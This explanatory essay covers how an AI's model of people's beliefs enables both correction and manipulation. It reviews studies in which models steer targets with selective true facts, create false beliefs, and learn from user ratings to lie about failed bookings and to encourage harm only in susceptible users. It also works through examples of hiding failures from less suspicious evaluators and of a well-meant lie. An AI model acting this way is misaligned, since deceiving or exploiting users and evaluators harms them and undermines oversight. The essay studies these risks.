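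The study also suggests an easier remedy: correcting the raters' beliefs before they rate anything. In simulations, Dandekar and colleagues found that training usually worked best when the rater's beliefs were close to an ideal that reflects what the agent can achieve after training, and that assuming a perfect agent often gave worse results. A developer who has tested the car can tell raters how well it steers. But this works only for things the developer knows, so the developer can't warn a reviewer about a vulnerability that nobody has found.

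## How a model of someone's beliefs can be used to mislead them

A system has to know what someone's mistake is to correct it, and it can use the same knowledge to mislead them. An agent that knows what the Python user can't see, for example, can either point it out or report a successful installation.

A belief model also lets a system choose whom to mislead. In the example of the failed CUDA installation, hiding the error helps the agent only if the evaluator isn't too suspicious of a silent log. Suppose the penalty for hiding it is still 1, and half of the evaluators are 50% sure that a silent log conceals a failure, while the other half are 90% sure. When the installation fails, an honest log scores −4 with every evaluator. A silent log scores −2 with the trusting evaluators and −4.4 with the suspicious ones. An agent that can't tell the two groups apart does best by always hiding failures,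 which averages −3.2. An agent that can tell them apart gains more approval, averaging −3, by hiding failures only from the trusting half. The evaluators most likely to investigate then see only honest logs.

Research that helps AI understand users' mistakes therefore also makes it more capable of taking advantage of them.

### Persuasion, correction and manipulation

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them. Correcting an error is persuasion that replaces a false belief with a true one. *Manipulation* is harder to define, and it doesn't require lying. A salesperson can steer a customer toward a bad purchase with carefully chosen true facts.

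In an appendix to their paper on inferring preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test that looks at where a system's influence leads. Let $V_R(a)$ be the total reward a person can expect, by their own reward function $R$, if the system takes action $a$ and the person then responds as they really would. The *regret* of $a$ is how far it falls short of the best action the system could have taken:

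$$\text{Regret}(a) = \max_{b} V_R(b) - V_R(a)$$

Under this proposal, a system manipulates people when it puts them in a situation where their own behavior leads to high regret. Suppose again that a working program is worth 2 to the Python user and a broken one is worth 0. If the system tells the user about the wrong environment, the regret is 0. If it falsely reports success and the user believes it, the regret is 2. The test also distinguishes an informative advertisement, which leads people to things they want, from a manipulative one.

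Armstrong and Mindermann point out two flaws in the test. It has no natural zero, so an agent that says nothing while the user struggles has the same regret as one that lies. It also doesn't account for self-determination, so a system that took over someone's decisions and made them perfectly would have a regret of 0.

The test is also hard to apply because it requires knowing $R$. People who buy a product because of a manipulative advertisement behave just like people who have come to want the product, so a system that learns from their purchases may infer that it has served them well.

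Even a system that tries to give people what they want might override them, according to the same appendix. Suppose a person can expect a reward of 10 if the system leaves them alone. The system could instead change them so that they pursue something very easy to get. This would lower their reward to 9.5 by their original standards, but the reward would be 100 if the new pursuit were what they really wanted. If the system gives that a probability of 1%, the change has an expected value of $0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5$, or about 10.4, so the system prefers to change the person.

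Adding two conditions brings the test closer to what people ordinarily mean by manipulation. A system manipulates people when it steers them through something they miss or get wrong, and they end up worse off by their own standards than if it had told them what it knew. Under this test, silence alone is no longer manipulation, but neither is a lie told for someone's own good.

### Steering with true facts

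Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested whether models can change someone's choice by using what that person knows and wants. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as how fast AI develops, how safe it is and how much the public trusts it. The persuader sees all nine effects, but the target can't see four of them. The persuader must tell the truth but may leave facts out.

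Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target starts out preferring C and would prefer B if it knew all the facts. It switches to A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn too many of the others. A persuader who succeeds has therefore led the target to a worse choice than it would have made with all the facts, without saying anything false.

The target was a simple program that believed every fact it was told. It answered questions about what it knew and wanted but never volunteered anything. When the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted from the start, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. When the persuader had to ask, people won 29% and o1-preview did significantly worse, mainly because it rarely asked.

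o1-preview showed more of this ability when the researchers changed the prompt. After seeing an example of a successful game, it won 60% of 20 games in which it had to ask questions. When the researchers made it choose at each turn between stating a fact and asking a question, it won 80% of 20 games.

A follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), tested a later OpenAI model, o3, and replaced the program with people as the targets. In one experiment the targets played a role with assigned values, and in another they chose by their own opinions. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal. Stating facts at random would persuade the program at most about 7.5% of the time.

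| Target | Persuader sees what the target knows and wants | Human persuaders | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 22% | 65% |
| Program | No | 29% | 6% |
| Person playing a role | Yes | 35% | 66% |
| Person playing a role | No | 34% | 51% |
| Person with their own opinions | Yes | 54% | 94% |
| Person with their own opinions | No | 37% | 43% |

o3 persuaded people without finding out much about them. When it couldn't see what the role-players knew and wanted, it asked about this only 0.4 times per game but stated more than four facts. The same facts would have won over the program in only 2% of those games. A system can therefore influence people without first working out what they believe, and removing belief models from AI would not remove this risk.

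Not all of this influence was harmful. Some role-players volunteered what they wanted to know, and some of the persuaders' proposals suited them better than their original choice. When a role-player and the program would have chosen differently given the same facts, the role-player's choice was almost always at least as good by the assigned values. These targets could be worse off than with full information but better off than if the persuader had left them alone, so whether they count as manipulated depends on which of those two outcomes is used for comparison.

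Seeing what people knew and wanted may have made o3 more persuasive. With people who had their own opinions, its success rate rose from 43% to 94%, but the 94% comes from only 18 games. The researchers excluded about two-thirds of the games in that experiment, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. The increase was not significant under looser exclusion rules. With role-players, the increase from 51% to 66% could be due to chance.

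### Creating a false belief through action

In the story of Maxi, his mother gave him a false belief by moving the chocolate while he was out. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) asked models to create false beliefs like this deliberately. In one example, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in the reception area. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to the reception area. Harder tasks combined up to three goals or involved what one person believes about another's beliefs.

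The researchers gave 600 tasks to each of six models and divided the same tasks among 40 people. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 48%. Two older, smaller models almost never succeeded.

Models and people were both better at creating true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for safety, but creating a false belief is a harder task because it requires keeping something from a person as well as showing them something. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, so it may shrink further as models improve.

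The study also compared creating beliefs with answering questions about them. For each task, the researchers wrote a story in which someone had already achieved the goal, then asked the model what each character believed. GPT-5 got at least one question wrong for 102 of the false-belief tasks, but it still created the intended beliefs in 74 of them. A test that only asks questions can therefore underestimate a model's ability to mislead.

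The researchers told the models which beliefs to create, so these results measure the models' ability to do this and not their inclination. The characters also obeyed every instruction and never wondered why someone was moving them. A teacher who arranges a demonstration also controls what people see, but does so to give them a true belief.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

Developers might unintentionally train a model to use such abilities against users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with some safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip and got an error that the user could not see. It learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

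In another setting, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. If users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged the harmful behavior, the model learned to encourage it. Since most real users would not do this, the researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users reward encouragement and the rest reward good advice. The model learned to use background descriptions to identify the 2% and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

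A simple calculation shows why training favors this. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 1 and good advice 0, and other users do the reverse.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 1.00 |

Only a model that can distinguish susceptible users from others can gain the last 0.02. Encouraging a user increases the model's expected gain once the probability that they are susceptible exceeds 50%. Other users outnumber susceptible ones by 49 to 1, so the model needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among susceptible users. A clue that appears in 90% of susceptible users' descriptions and 1% of other users' descriptions would raise the probability from 2% to 65%.

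Approval training can therefore produce a model of the user even if the developers never designed one. A system trained this way can mislead people without modeling them, as the simulated robot hand did, but it earns more reward with a model of the user wherever users differ in what they will accept. The model may be crude, and could simply link certain traits to certain replies without representing what anyone believes.

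The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning after training in which 10% of users were susceptible to manipulation. It reasoned differently about two versions of a user who differed only in the traits that marked one as susceptible. It almost always justified harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good, sometimes while writing out a plan to deceive them. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an answer, so this is weak evidence that the model planned its manipulation.

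Targeted manipulation was hard to detect and prevent. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data to training did little to reduce the harmful behavior. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

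The main limitation of the study is that a language model played the users. The researchers decided what susceptible users would reward and described those users in ways that suggested they were gullible, though the effect persisted without those hints. Real susceptible users might be harder to recognize, but a real service may have much more information about each user than a short description provides.

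### Keeping AI ignorant of human minds

If an AI needs knowledge of people to manipulate them, one response is to withhold that knowledge. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more work on powerful AI systems that don't model people at all. Their main argument is that people can check such a system's work more reliably. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people review the design. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what reviewers like, it may have produced a design that only looks good. They compare an AI that does this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject.

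Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the reviewers approve every good design and 5% of the bad ones. An approved design then has about a 95% chance of being good. If the AI knows what the reviewers miss and uses that to get every bad design past them, the chance falls to 50%, the same as for an unreviewed design.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming errors. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write, meaning that a small mistake could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. A system that knows nothing about people might still fail, but its failures would be less likely to exploit their weaknesses. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that some risk remains, though they expect it to be weaker for such a system. If developers keep rejecting and repairing systems until one passes review, they may still select one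 whose work fools them.

A related idea, *mind-blindness*, came out of the 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge. In the example of the diamond and the vault, developers would train a detector to find information in the reporter about what a human would conclude, then penalize the reporter when the detector found any. This might prevent the reporter from becoming a human simulator, but it might also train the reporter to store the information in a form the detector can't read.

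*Thoughts on Human Models* also lists reasons why it would be hard to keep an AI ignorant of people. Almost any useful task contains some information about people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it. People's instructions leave out much of what they care about, and it is hard to see how a system could fill the gaps without modeling the people who gave them. An AI trained in an artificial world might learn little about people, but one trained on human writing will learn a great deal, so today's language models cannot be kept ignorant.

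An AI that doesn't model beliefs also can't notice when it is misleading someone. "Installation successful" is true if the package has just been reinstalled, but a system has to represent what the Python user believes to realize that the user will take it to mean the program now works. Training can still select replies that happen to deceive, even if the system can't plan a deception around someone's beliefs. If people judge the system's work, it will also learn something about them from their judgments.

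Keeping an AI ignorant of people is therefore more promising for work that a computer can check, such as proving theorems, than for an assistant that takes instructions. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should decide early whether an AI will model people, and then have it do so either very well or not at all.

### One traveler and three objectives

Another reply to the case against belief modeling is that whether a system misleads people depends on its objective rather than its belief model. One way to test this is to change the objective and the belief model while keeping the user and the false belief the same.

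Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to book the 6 p.m. flight to New York, where she has a meeting the next morning. She believes the flight has seats, but it is full, and she can't see the error the booking tool returns. A 4 p.m. flight still has seats. The table shows what an assistant would do under each of three objectives, with and without a model of what she believes.

| Objective | With a belief model | Without a belief model |
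|---|---|---|
| Her approval, given right after the reply | Says "booked" if she seems unlikely to check | Says "booked" to everyone, if this usually gets good ratings |
| Her literal request, a seat at 6 p.m. | Keeps trying for the full flight | Keeps trying for the full flight |
| Her goal, reaching the meeting | Explains that the flight is full and offers the one at 4 p.m. | Books the 4 p.m. flight but may not think to tell her |

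If the belief model stays the same and only the objective changes, the assistant helps her instead of lying to her, which supports the claim. But the belief model also matters. An assistant that seeks approval uses it to tailor its lies to what she believes. An assistant that serves her goal needs it because if it books the 4 p.m. flight without realizing that she still expects to leave at 6, she will miss the plane. Only an assistant that follows the literal request acts the same with or without the belief model. So the objective determines whether knowledge of her beliefs helps or harms her, and the quality of that knowledge affects how much.

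The comparison depends on developers being able to choose the objective, but in practice they choose a training signal. The assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings learned to lie about its bookings. If the traveler rated the assistant after her trip, even an objective based on approval would favor the 4 p.m. flight.

Serving her goal doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose she dislikes leaving work early, and the assistant predicts that she would turn down the 4 p.m. flight and miss the meeting. It could falsely tell her that the airline has moved her 6 p.m. flight to 4. She would get to the meeting, and if the assistant counts only that as her reward, the lie has a regret of zero. To rule out the lie, the objective has to include her interest in deciding for herself, knowing the facts, whether the meeting is worth leaving work early.
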